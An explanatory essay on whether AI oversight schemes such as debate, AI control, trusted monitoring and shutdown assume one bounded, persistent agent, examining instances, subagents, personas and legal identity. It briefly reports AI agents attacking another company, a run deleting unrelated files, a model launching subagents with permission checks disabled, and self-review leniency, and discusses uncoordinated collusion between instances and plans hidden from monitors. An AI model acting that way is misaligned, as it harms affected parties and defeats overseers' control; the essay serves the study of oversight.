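# Do AI oversight protocols assume a single bounded agent?

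## Oversight schemes and the systems they watch

AI oversight protocols are procedures by which people question, check, restrict or switch off an AI system that they have reason not to trust completely. Researchers design many of them for systems more capable than the people overseeing them, so other AI systems often serve as judges or monitors. Four kinds recur in the literature: debate, AI control, trusted monitoring (a form of AI control), and shutdown schemes. Researchers usually refer to "the AI" as if it were a single thing. People disagree about whether that thing would be the trained model, a single run of it, or the character that users talk to, and the answer matters to anyone responsible for switching the AI off.

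Suppose a company has several hundred runs of one model working on its software. An engineer notices that one run has deleted files unrelated to its task, stops it, and writes "AI stopped" in the log. The engineer has stopped that run, but the others continue, and the trained model is still on a server, where a new run can start from it within seconds. If the stopped run left notes in a shared folder, the others can still read them. If the deletion came from a tendency the model acquired in training, every remaining run probably has it too, but if it came from an odd sentence in that run's instructions, perhaps none of them does.

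In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, a user can select one of several running agents (models running with tools that let them act on files, programs or websites) and press a key to stop it. According to the tool's documentation, a message from the main session will not restart an agent that the user stopped this way. The user can still resume it, which starts a new run under the old ID with the whole earlier history. An agent that the main session stopped, however, can restart as soon as it receives another message.

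The number of agents can be far larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 700 agents that took part in an attack on another company in July 2026, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in a test. OpenAI first stopped the active test runs, then locked down the underlying models some days later.

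### How one model becomes many running systems

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. In training, the developer adjusts the weights, first on an enormous body of text and then on many scored tasks, until the outputs improve by the developer's measure. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can load identical copies on a thousand machines at once.

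A little notation makes the rest easier to state. Write θ for the weights and c for the text that the model has before it. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one):

p(next token | c, θ)

The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text c, called the context, and repeats. An instance is one run of the model on one conversation or task, with its own context. Two instances of the same model share θ but can differ in their context, the files and tools they can access, and the tokens drawn at random. If they begin with the same context, their outputs can continue to diverge after the first token on which they differ.

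A context usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that runs the service. The rest consists of the user's messages, the model's earlier outputs, and the contents of any files or web pages the instance has opened. The context has a length limit, and when a long job nears that limit, the software typically replaces older material with a summary. The weights ordinarily stay fixed throughout, so whatever an instance learns while working is in the context and is lost with the context unless something saves it.

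A model's surroundings can change its behaviour even when its weights, θ, stay the same. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's evaluation of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure while it works on hacking exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness (the software that feeds a model text and carries out its actions). This is the developer's own figure for one kind of misbehaviour, and it doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness. Still, a difference that large makes it hard to infer an instance's conduct from its weights alone.

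Developers also change a model's weights after its initial training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples or goals, which produces new weights, θ′. A developer can fine-tune the same model in several directions to produce a family of related models. Developers call everything after the initial pass over text "post-training", and OpenAI says this stage shapes much of a model's behaviour. For that reason, OpenAI counts an internal model as distinct from GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September 2026, although the two belong to one family.

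Product names follow these lines only loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied a release, covers both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as two configurations of a single new model. Conversely, one job can pass between models. A Claude Code user can list fallback models, and if an agent's model becomes unavailable partway through a job, the software moves the agent to the next model on the list and the job continues. In the notation above, c continues but θ changes.

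Users mostly interact directly with a persona, a recognisable character whose traits and apparent values are expressed in the model's outputs. Training makes some personas much more likely than others, and the system prompt can adjust the usual persona or replace it. A single instance can produce several personas, as when someone asks for a dialogue between two fictional people.

An instance can also start other instances. A subagent is an instance that another instance launches to do part of a job. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, opened to chase a side question without losing the main thread. The launching instance writes a message that sets out the task. The subagent receives that message along with its own system prompt and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions, but it does not receive the conversation that led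 up to the task. It works in its own context and sends back a final report, so the launching instance ordinarily never has the intermediate steps before it. (Claude Code also offers a fork, a subagent that starts with the entire conversation so far.)

A user-defined subagent runs on its parent's model by default, but the user can assign it a different one, so a group of subagents may not all share the same weights. Subagents can launch their own subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation. Claude Code ordinarily limits a session to 20 subagents running at once, but it does not limit the total launched during the session. A few hours of work by "Claude" can therefore involve many instances, most of them short-lived.

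Some agent systems keep information from one run to the next. Claude Code lets a user give a subagent a memory directory that persists across conversations. When a later instance of that subagent starts, the software copies up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file into its context, and the instance can read and revise the files as it works. Anthropic recommends keeping the directory with the project's code, where colleagues can share it, so notes from an instance on one person's machine can end up in the context of an instance on another's. Google says agents in Antigravity, its development environment for AI agents, save useful context and pieces of code to a knowledge base for future tasks. Google's *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* describes a way for programmers to resume an earlier session with its files and state intact. Shared memory of this kind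 carries text from one context into another without changing the model's weights.

### Four schemes for overseeing an AI

In debate, two AI debaters argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, either a person or another model. Each debater tries to expose the faults in the other's case, and the developer rewards the winner during training. Proponents hope that a true answer is easier to defend against a capable critic than a false one, so that the judge can reach correct verdicts on questions too hard for the judge to settle alone.

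In AI control, the developer assumes that the AI may have bad aims and may be working against the safeguards, and looks for safeguards that would still prevent serious harm. Typical measures include limiting what the AI can access, checking its outputs, and requiring human approval for risky steps. If these measures work, safety does not depend on the developer having given the AI good aims.

Trusted monitoring is a control measure in which one model checks the work of a stronger model that developers trust less. The developers believe the monitor is safe, often because it is too weak to carry out a plot. It rates how suspicious the stronger model's outputs are, and people then examine the most suspicious ones. This is meant to focus limited human attention on the few outputs that need it.

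In shutdown schemes, people keep the power to halt the system, and the designers try to ensure that it has no reason to resist. Corrigibility is the broader disposition to accept correction and shutdown and to preserve overseers' ability to impose them. If developers get a corrigible AI's aims wrong, they can still stop it and fix the mistake.

Similar schemes are already part of company policy. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers or acts, in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations where models at or above a certain capability use tools. Automated alerts page its staff. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause "the relevant activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually aims to make the shutdown procedure run without human intervention. According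 to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI also described Astra as its first model whose training other models had a significant role in supervising. These company procedures may differ in some ways from the research protocols.

### Models at work in teams

Large developers now design for situations like that of the engineer with several hundred runs. OpenAI trains and deploys multi-agent systems. It intends most agents in training and evaluation to work in isolation, but in a fraction of cases it enables features that let a model delegate to other agents, which can then communicate with one another. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI (2026) also describes "dots", always-on agents that all run on that model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on multi-agent orchestration as well as standard areas such as software engineering and mathematical reasoning,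 according to that model's system card.

Google has gone furthest in advertising teams of agents. Its manual page *Swarm (/swarm)* describes an Antigravity command that runs named agents in parallel on one task, with a shared message board and a verifier that checks their output. An earlier feature, Teamwork, keeps a team of agents on a problem for hours or days. Google (2026) credits such teams, running on its Gemini 3.7 Flash model, with solving seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, for which a computer checked the proof. The same setup built a detailed processor simulator from scratch that could boot a small operating system. In another demonstration, a team needed very little human input to reproduce a light version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself.

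Anthropic's version has the most detailed public description, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. One session leads and launches several teammates, each a separate instance with its own context. The teammates take jobs from a shared task list and write to one another by name through mailboxes. They run on the lead's model unless the user chooses otherwise. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work. In one example, which looks much like debate, five teammates take rival explanations of a software fault and try to disprove each other's, and the user gets any consensus they reach.

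All of these sources are vendors' documents, so they are good evidence that companies build, test and sell these systems, but poor evidence of how many customers use them. Agent teams in Claude Code are experimental, and users have to switch them on; Google offers the swarm command as a preview. Subagents, by contrast, are standard in Claude Code, which launches them without being asked, so anyone who uses the tool for substantial work has probably had several instances working on it. The developers' own staff use subagents too, and while monitoring internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched them with permission checks disabled.

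When a teammate in an Anthropic agent team needs permission for an action, the request appears in the lead's session, where the user answers it. In the tool's automatic mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block) does much of this work instead. It evaluates each action of an ordinary subagent and reviews the subagent's work and final report before the parent receives them. It also reads every message between teammates before delivery. An approval that one agent passes on to another does not count as the user's consent.

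The user can stop a team member by pressing a key, as in the opening example. The lead can also send a shutdown request, and the teammate either exits or rejects the request with an explanation. Either way there can be a delay, because a teammate finishes its current step before it shuts down. When the whole session ends, the software deletes the team's configuration folder but keeps the task list on disk so that a resumed session can pick up the unfinished jobs.

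## What it means to treat an AI as one bounded agent

The engineer who wrote "AI stopped" in the log assumed that there was one AI, that it was in the run that had just ended, and that it would otherwise have kept pursuing the same goals. Many oversight schemes rest on a more careful version of this idea, the single-agent assumption that the overseen system is one bounded, persistent agent with stable goals. An "agent" here is anything whose behaviour people can predict well by treating it as pursuing goals, whether or not it is conscious.

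The assumption contains five claims:

- Boundary: a line separates the AI from its surroundings, so that every computation, file and tool falls on one side or the other.
- Unity: one set of goals lies inside that line.
- Persistence: the same agent is there throughout the period that matters to the overseers.
- Stability: its goals do not change during that period.
- Count: someone who knew all the facts could say how many such agents there are.

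A system can break any one of these and keep the other four. For example, an agent that tidies a company's photo archive might write a small program to delete duplicates every night. There is one agent, with one aim that never changes, but it is unclear whether the program is part of the AI or something the AI made. If someone stops the agent but forgets the program, the program will keep deleting photos.

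An AI can fail to act as one agent even within a single short conversation. Suppose training has pushed an airline's booking assistant towards honest advice, while the airline's system prompt pushes it to sell insurance that most customers don't need. The assistant warns some customers off the insurance and presses it on others, depending on how they word the question. The conflict stays the same throughout the conversation, and no single set of goals predicts the answers. Such conflicts may be common. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, says that an agent's goals are generalisations from its training data, two kinds of reward, the system prompt, the user's request and the environment, and that these often conflict.

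To illustrate persistence, suppose a company replaces the model behind its translation service with a rival developer's model that pursues the same goals in the same way. Customers notice no difference, but the safety test that the old model passed did not test the model now running.

Stability fails when a long conversation gradually moves an instance from the helpful assistant to a character with different values. The boundary is as clear as before, and the instance remembers everything. Its goals are coherent at each point, but the goals it ends with are not the ones the developer checked.

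Finally, suppose eighteen instances of one model, all with the same instructions, search different parts of an archive for the same missing contract. They start and finish together. Each instance has a clear boundary, as does the whole group, and everything inside either boundary has the same goal. The group could count as one agent or as eighteen, so a rule that lets each agent spend $100 could allow a total of $100 or $1,800.

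### Candidates for the individual

Some of these verdicts depend on what one takes "the AI" to be. For example, someone who identifies it with the translation service will say that it survived the change of model. Philosophers call this the individuation problem. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss six main candidates for what the AI is, two of which they introduce. The candidates imply different accounts of what happened when the engineer stopped one run.

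| Candidate | What it is | After the engineer stops one run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and the procedure for computing with them | Untouched |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model for some period | Probably still at work on other conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware | Ended, unless someone resumes the conversation |
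| Thread | A series of virtual instances, each taking over the context of the last | Halted, until some model takes over the context |
| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active | Ended, perhaps earlier if the character had already changed |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in one model that produce a particular persona | Still active wherever that persona appears |

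The philosopher David Chalmers favours threads as the candidate for what people talk to when they talk to a language model. The abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the things people talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have real minds. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers wants a candidate that processes the inputs and outputs, lasts through the conversation, has coherent beliefs and desires, has the ones it appears to have, and forms a single system.

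The model does badly by these criteria. It is an abstract function that could exist without anyone running it, and it doesn't change during a conversation, while the thing one talks to seems to. It also behaves very differently in different contexts, a point Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman emphasize. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, and that no simple set of beliefs and desires predicts everything a model does across all its conversations. A single instance is much easier to predict, because it will usually try to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals its prompt adds.

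Hardware doesn't provide a clear boundary either. A service can compute one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while each machine works on many other conversations at the same time. Derek Shiller concludes that starting with a physical system and asking whether it is organised like a mind yields no natural candidate, because no machine corresponds to one conversation. He thinks it more promising to start with the pattern of activity and accept whatever hardware it runs on. That approach leads to the virtual instance, or to the thread if a conversation can change models and remain the same individual. Claude Code's fallback list allows a conversation to change models in this way.

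*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* reports that Chalmers compares an individual spread over several machines to an online shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world but which nobody regards as fictional. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the question of physical location interesting but thinks it leads to a dead end. That may be right for someone who only wants to describe a conversation, but the question matters to an engineer who has to stop something, because the rows of the table call for different actions.

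### Birch's objection and the reply from attention

Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate for an agent that lasts through a conversation, so on his view the lasting character a user seems to be talking to is an illusion. A model produces each token in a separate forward pass, one complete run of the computation from input to output. In people, memories, beliefs and character connect one moment to the next. Birch finds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one forward pass to another, and he considers that connection far too weak.

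Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch has left out attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. At each layer of the network, components called attention heads compute three lists of numbers for every token. The key indicates what kind of information is available at that token, the value holds the information, and the query indicates what the current token calls for. In simplified form, one head brings this to token t:

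Σ a(t, s) · v(s), summed over all tokens s up to t

Here v(s) is the value at token s, and a(t, s) is a weight that grows with the match between the query at t and the key at s. The software stores the keys and values so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

A lot of information travels this way. In Llama 3 70B, an open model far smaller than the leading ones, the token at position 101 draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions, or 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information looks like an intention. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Before Claude had written the first word of that line, when "rabbit" was nowhere in the transcript, internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared and then steered the line towards ending on that word.

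Birch's side can still reply that attention carries very little information beyond what the transcript and the weights already determine. A second server can rebuild the stored keys and values almost exactly by processing the conversation again. Beckmann and Butlin have a stronger case if the causal route matters as well as the information, and their small experiment supports them on this point. They took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine" and altered the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier words, leaving the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the altered model called itself a language model every time, while the unaltered one never did.

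The rabbit example matters more for oversight than the metaphysics does, because a plan can form early in an instance and shape what it does later without appearing in the text that a monitor reads. This gives us a real basis for treating the instance as something that persists within one run.

Attention also gives Beckmann and Butlin a reason to prefer virtual instances to threads. When a conversation switches models, the new model can't use the old one's keys and values, so it has to build its own from the transcript. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the new model might work toward a different ending, such as "grew into a lifelong habit". They conclude that such a conversation probably hosts one mind after another. When the same model moves to a different server, it rebuilds nearly the same internal states, and they leave open whether this continues the old instance or starts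 a new one that repeats its history.

### Treating personas as individuals

All of these candidates face a problem when an instance changes character during a conversation. If values are what make something one agent, perhaps the agent ends when the values change. On the instance-persona view, which rests on this idea, a conversation that moves from the assistant to another character contains two individuals in succession.

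Beckmann and Butlin test the persona view against the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through the head in 1848. Acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but most people would say he was the same man with a changed personality. A defender of the persona view can answer that Gage kept his body, and that bodily continuity matters less for software. Memory is harder for the defender to explain. The new character can draw on everything stored under the old one, including the old one's plans, so on this view it would have to be a new individual that begins already connected to someone else's mental history.

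On the model-persona view, the individual extends across conversations. Suppose a user grows attached to a character over many weeks, loses the account, and later gets the same model to take on that character again. Many users would say they had recovered the same companion, and on this view they are right, because the same mechanisms in the same model are at work again. One such individual can be active in thousands of conversations at once, with no memory passing between them, and it can believe in one conversation what it denies in another. But the view only covers individuals within one model, so a persona that recurs in models with different weights would need some further argument to count as a single individual.

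Both persona views need a way to tell a real change of character from a passing mood, and the model-persona view also needs personas that one can identify again in later conversations. Beckmann and Butlin hope that a model's internal activity falls into separate regions, each corresponding to a stable character, but they describe the evidence as partial. The only study to map the wider space of characters covered three open models and 275 roles. They also point out that if training left a model with only one persona, the model-persona would be hard to tell apart from the model itself.

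They don't choose between the virtual instance and the two persona views, and they allow that different purposes may call for different answers. That is reasonable in philosophy, but an oversight scheme can't leave the question open, because a test of the model, a limit on an instance and a judgement about a persona's character apply to different things.

### The aspen grove and the assumption of a unitary actor

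Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggests that the single-agent picture comes naturally because in people, all the things we might call the agent coincide. When Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, nobody had to ask whether the climber was his body, his mind or his love of mountaineering. Kulveit thinks plants are a better guide to AI. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, consists of about 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from a single root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the rest standing, so a forester has good reason to count each tree separately, but a biologist has equally good reason to count the whole grove as one organism. It would be harder to decide how to count a cutting planted a hundred miles away, or a genetically different branch grafted onto one of the trunks.

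AI instances resemble the trees fairly closely. They share weights as the trees share genes, and one can end while the others continue. A copy of the weights on another company's server is like the distant cutting, and a subagent that runs on a different model is like the graft.

Kulveit argues that human ideas of individuality mislead people in two opposite directions. One is to expect too much coherence, as if an AI had a person's fixed character and lasting motives, when its behaviour changes with the context and with who it infers it is talking to. This casts doubt on the assumption that an AI is unified and stable, and on any experiment that judges a model's lasting values by one artificial dilemma. OpenAI's results with and without ChatGPT's system prompt and harness raise the same doubts.

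Human ideas also lead people to expect too little coordination between AI instances. Two people in separate rooms can't easily act together without a plan, but two instances with the same training might, because each can treat its own inclination as evidence of what the other will do. Kulveit compares this to holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make your hands fence. You can easily stage a fight, but a real one is nearly impossible because you already know what each hand is about to do. A scheme that sets two instances against each other may therefore involve fewer independent agents than its designers assume.

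These comparisons are meant to correct intuitions and do so well, but experiments are needed to find out how often, and how well, instances coordinate without communicating. The blogger Beren goes further and openly speculates that individuality may come in degrees, with specialised subagents related to a larger AI roughly as cells are to a body. If so, the question of how many agents there are might have no whole-number answer.

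In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that studies of very capable AI borrowed the rational-agent model from theories of human decision-making and applied it to systems that needn't resemble a decision-maker. He also argues that a system of several agents differs in structure from a single agent, even when every member is rational.

An old voting paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, shows how this can happen. Let three agents rank the options A, B and C:

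Agent 1: A, B, C
Agent 2: B, C, A
Agent 3: C, A, B

If a group of three decides by majority vote, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each by two votes to one. Each member has consistent preferences, but the group has no consistent ranking of the options, so no single set of goals can account for its choices. An overseer cannot identify the group's top choice because it has none.

In a later piece, Drexler says the unitary picture assumes that one agent holds the goals and plans, which may be hidden, and carries out the actions itself while people try to control it. He proposes instead that some models generate plans on request, others criticise them, and others carry out limited steps with fixed budgets, while people choose among the plans. Because the work is divided by role, any of the models could be extremely capable. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be suitable for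 a narrow task such as driving a car. Critics doubt that the division would remove the danger. One objection, which Drexler quotes and responds to, is that either the separate parts will lack real intelligence or one of them will have enough to recreate the original problem.

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, traces people's expectation of a persistent self to evolution, which selected whole organisms that kept themselves alive. AI developers select weights, designs and training methods that perform tasks well, and nothing in that process directly rewards a system for lasting. When many copies of a deployed system learn from pooled experience, as a fleet of vehicles might, knowledge passes from one version to the next without any continuing individual.

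Drexler's argument is a good one against assuming persistence by default, but it is weaker when applied to the products companies now sell. He grants that some kinds of training, imitation of human writing, design choices or economic pressure can produce agents with lasting goals. OpenAI already sells always-on agents. Anyone overseeing such a system has to find out whether it persists, and they can't infer that from the method of selection alone.

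### Thin and thick identity

Lawyers face the same problem when an AI causes damage and someone must be held responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI improve its slow internet connection. A Claude agent launches seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and works with a group of small Qwen models and the family's Alexa. Three months later the FBI arrives because the improved connection has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen instances no longer exist. An agent calling itself Claude approved the route, and no one will admit to having run it.

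The article separates two kinds of identity an investigator might want to establish. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human principal, the person or company on whose behalf the AI acted, much as banks check who owns an account. Thick identity distinguishes the AI agents themselves, by sorting models, instances and subagents into separate, lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Sorting them this way comes very close to requiring all five claims of the single-agent assumption.

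Thin identity is easier to achieve and enough for many purposes. If every action carries a customer's account number, the provider can stop every instance running under that account by suspending it, without having to settle what the agent is. But the customer may be bankrupt, abroad or dead, and even a careful customer can't supervise each of the thousands of decisions that made the agent worth using. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to act on AI agents directly, through penalties that make harmful conduct a poor way to reach their goals.

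Penalties work only if they fall on the right agent. The article illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied so long as one of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to everything and leave Betty free to carry on. The law should treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second because their goals are connected differently, even though their bodies and genes are the same.

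For AI systems those connections are hard to establish. Instances work in swarms and across models from different companies. An agent may have every part replaced over time, or exist for only a few minutes. Developers can copy the weights alone, the weights with a prompt, or a whole conversation. People can't yet reliably read goals from a model's internals, so they have to infer them from behaviour, but instances with different goals can behave alike.

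Copying an AI creates a problem even for a precise definition of its identity. In *The problem of AI identity*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy hold that an AI remains the same as long as each state causes the next. They conclude that every copy is identical to the original but not to the other copies. Ordinary identity doesn't allow this, because if copy 1 is the original and the original is copy 2, then copy 1 is copy 2. Derek Parfit's thought experiments about people who split in two raised the same difficulty. Ziesche and Yampolskiy's relation therefore can't be used to count agents.

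### Firms, states and useful simplifications

A sceptic may find this too careful. Economists, diplomats and judges routinely treat a firm or a state as a single actor and get useful results, though nobody believes it is literally one mind. "The AI" could be a similar simplification.

Treating an AI as one bounded agent is often good enough. An economist predicting whether higher steel prices will make cars more expensive can treat the car maker as one profit-seeking actor and ignore the quarrels among its managers. A user who expects Claude to help with a French essay doesn't need a theory of threads. The simplification is good enough when it is right most of the time and people notice its mistakes early enough to correct them easily.

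The comparison with firms also proves less than it appears to. A firm behaves somewhat like a single actor partly because law and accounting make it do so. A register records how many companies exist, property law separates a company's assets from everyone else's, and its officers have defined authority to act for it. As Arbel and colleagues point out, a corporation survives the replacement of all its parts, and a court can hold it liable without finding out which employee was at fault. But individuals within a firm can be liable too. If a shop worker attacks a customer, the worker is liable as well as the employer. Similarly, one can treat a state as a single actor when predicting that it will rearm if its neighbour does, but a ceasefire that its president signs is worth little if a general with a private army ignores it.

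AI systems mostly lack such institutions, and Arbel and colleagues propose to create one. Their "algorithmic corporation" would be a legal entity that AIs run and identifiable people own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, but its acts would be legally valid only if they carried its digital certificate. The AIs running it would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others could waste or steal its assets. Badly organised corporations would run out of money and disappear. Over time, the surviving ones would behave like agents with coherent goals, giving the law stable entities to which it could apply.

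No such corporation exists yet, so this is a prediction about incentives. It relies partly on selection, which takes time, and a badly organised corporation could do serious harm before it went bankrupt. In any case, the proposal concedes the main point against the sceptic, since it doesn't assume that bounded, persistent, countable AI agents already exist and describes an institution to produce them.

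Describing a group as one agent doesn't establish whether the group is safe. *A Phylogeny of Agents* considers a firm staffed entirely by AIs, which an observer could describe as a market, as a system that predicts its surroundings, or as a single agent maximising some quantity. The firm can count as aligned under one of these descriptions and misaligned under another. If a safety claim holds only under the description its author chose, the author needs to justify that choice.

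A simplification that holds in 99 cases out of 100 is excellent for forecasting, but a guarantee against serious harm is mostly about the remaining case. The exceptions may not be random either, because an AI with bad aims could have reason to act exactly when its overseers have misjudged an agent's boundary or the number of agents. A safety guarantee depends on the single-agent assumption if a step in the argument for that guarantee becomes invalid when one of the five claims is false.

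Suppose a company has two AI reviewers check every change to its software, and each misses one dangerous change in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same dangerous change one time in a hundred. If they are two instances of one model with the same instructions and blind spots, the figure could be as high as one in ten, even if neither has a harmful goal. The company would then be counting two reviewers when, for catching dangerous changes, it has little more than one. Instead of relying on the count, it could plant known faults and measure how often both reviewers miss them, though the result would hold only for similar faults.

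## When two actions come from the same AI, and how to audit a protocol

The company with two AI reviewers had two instances of one model, so it could reasonably say it had two AIs or one. Debate has the same ambiguity. People call the judge and the two debaters three AIs because training gives them different incentives, yet the debaters have nearly the same prompts, and all three may descend from the same weights. Hebbar (2024), in *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, deals with this by asking in what respect two actions came from the same AI. An action is any piece of output, from a single token to a whole report. An overseer can answer this question without first deciding what counts as the AI.

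### Seven sameness relations

Hebbar distinguishes seven such respects, or sameness relations:

- Shared pretraining: the models that produced the two actions come from one initial training run.
- Identical parameters: exactly the same weights produced both actions. ("Parameters" is another word for weights.)
- Shared context: the model had some of the same text before it at both actions.
- Shared activations: both actions depend on the same activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on its way to an output.
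- Shared memory: the runs behind both actions could use the same store of notes or files.
- Shared reward: in training, one score adjusted the weights for both actions.
- Shared role in training: both actions come from one class of contexts, which the developer trained with its own kind of incentive and which the model can tell apart from other classes.

Two agents with identical parameters must share the same pretraining, but further training can give agents with the same pretraining different parameters. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5, a model that works with subagents, trained the main agent while holding the subagents fixed. Once that training began, the main agent and its subagents had different parameters despite their shared pretraining. Two instances of one model in separate conversations have the same parameters but different contexts.

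Models with shared pretraining may have the same random starting weights, the same training text, or the same data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated these factors. If researchers give a model a preference for some animal, have it write lists of numbers, and train a second model on the lists, the second model can acquire the preference too. In one family of small models, 97% of the second models preferred the animal more than every untreated control did when both models had started as the same model. The figure was 47% when they shared the starting weights but not the data order, and 19% when they shared neither. Under a different training method, transfer was not consistently stronger between closely related models. These experiments mostly used tiny models and harmless preferences, but they give an overseer reason not to assume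 that hidden influence occurs only within a model family.

Shared context and shared activations usually go together, because a model that processes two texts with the same opening computes the same activations for that opening (apart from small hardware differences). But if software puts new text at the front, the old text can be shared without its activations. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system in which a browsing agent becomes a reviewer. The agent gets a new system prompt and new tools but keeps the record of its earlier work. If the new prompt comes first, the model has to compute new activations for that whole record. This matters because activations can carry a plan that the text doesn't show, as the "rabbit" experiment demonstrated.

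The reverse case used to be hypothetical. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, trained software to translate stored keys and values between Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The receiving model could then answer questions about a passage that only the other model had processed, with about 95% of the accuracy it reached by reading the passage itself. Its answers depended on the other model's activations even though the two models had different weights and pretraining. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) reports that a similar exchange gave answers 3 to 5% more accurate than an exchange of text. Lee and colleagues used models with three or four billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading systems.

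Two instances share memory if both can open the same notes folder, even if neither has read any of it yet. Because the weights usually stay fixed after training, a shared folder may be the main place where knowledge and plans build up over weeks of work.

Whether two actions share a reward can be independent of all of this. A developer might have two instances solve different halves of a mathematics problem and reward both according to the combined answer, or let Claude and a GPT model take turns in a game and train them as one player. Conversely, a single model can play the red, blue and green sides of a game in one conversation, with a separate reward for each. The three players share activations but have no direct incentive to help one another. Unless the developer prevents it, though, training on red's reward also adjusts the earlier computations that blue and green rely on. Reward can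 also be partly shared. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, the main agent's training depends on the team's result, but a subagent isn't penalized for a team failure if it helped, or rewarded for a team success if it did harm.

The two debaters in a debate have the same role in training but opposed rewards. Roles can also differ when the weights are identical. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), one model invents problems and solves them, and the two roles differ only in their prompts and rewards. The model has to be able to distinguish the roles to behave differently in them. Hebbar is unsure how much having the same role in training matters.

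### One patch and three runs

Suppose a programmer asks a coding model to fix a login page. One run reads the request and writes a patch, a small change to the software. A second run of the same weights gets the patch and instructions to review it, but not the programmer's request. A version of the model fine-tuned for summaries then reads the patch and the review and writes a three-line summary for the manager. The writer and the reviewer can open the project's notes folder, but the summariser can't. The model's developer trained the three tasks separately, rewarding code that passed its tests, reviews that found faults people could confirm, and summaries that readers liked.

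| Relation | Writer and reviewer | Writer and summariser | Reviewer and summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identical parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Shared context | The patch only | The patch only | The patch and the review |
| Shared activations | No | No | No |
| Shared memory | Yes | No | No |
| Shared reward | No | No | No |
| Shared role in training | No | No | No |

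The writer and the reviewer are the same AI in three respects, different in three, and partly the same in one. Adding up these answers is pointless because each row concerns a different risk. The parameters row is relevant to a possible flaw from training, while the memory row is relevant to whether the writer might have left a message for the reviewer.

A small change in procedure can alter the answers. If the programmer asks for the review in the writer's conversation, the two actions share the whole context and its activations. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to judge their work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it than in a fresh one, while telling them who wrote it makes little difference. A fresh conversation removes most of the shared context and all of the shared activations, so the comparison can't show which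 of them causes the leniency.

OpenAI runs something close to the first two steps. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, and that reviewing is trained separately. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that the model wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. OpenAI takes this, with some caution, as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on the model's own code. I would put little weight on it, because neither figure includes faults that both the writer and the reviewer miss.

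In a separate test on faults people had already found, the reviewer caught a larger share of the faults in human-written code than of those in the model's own code.

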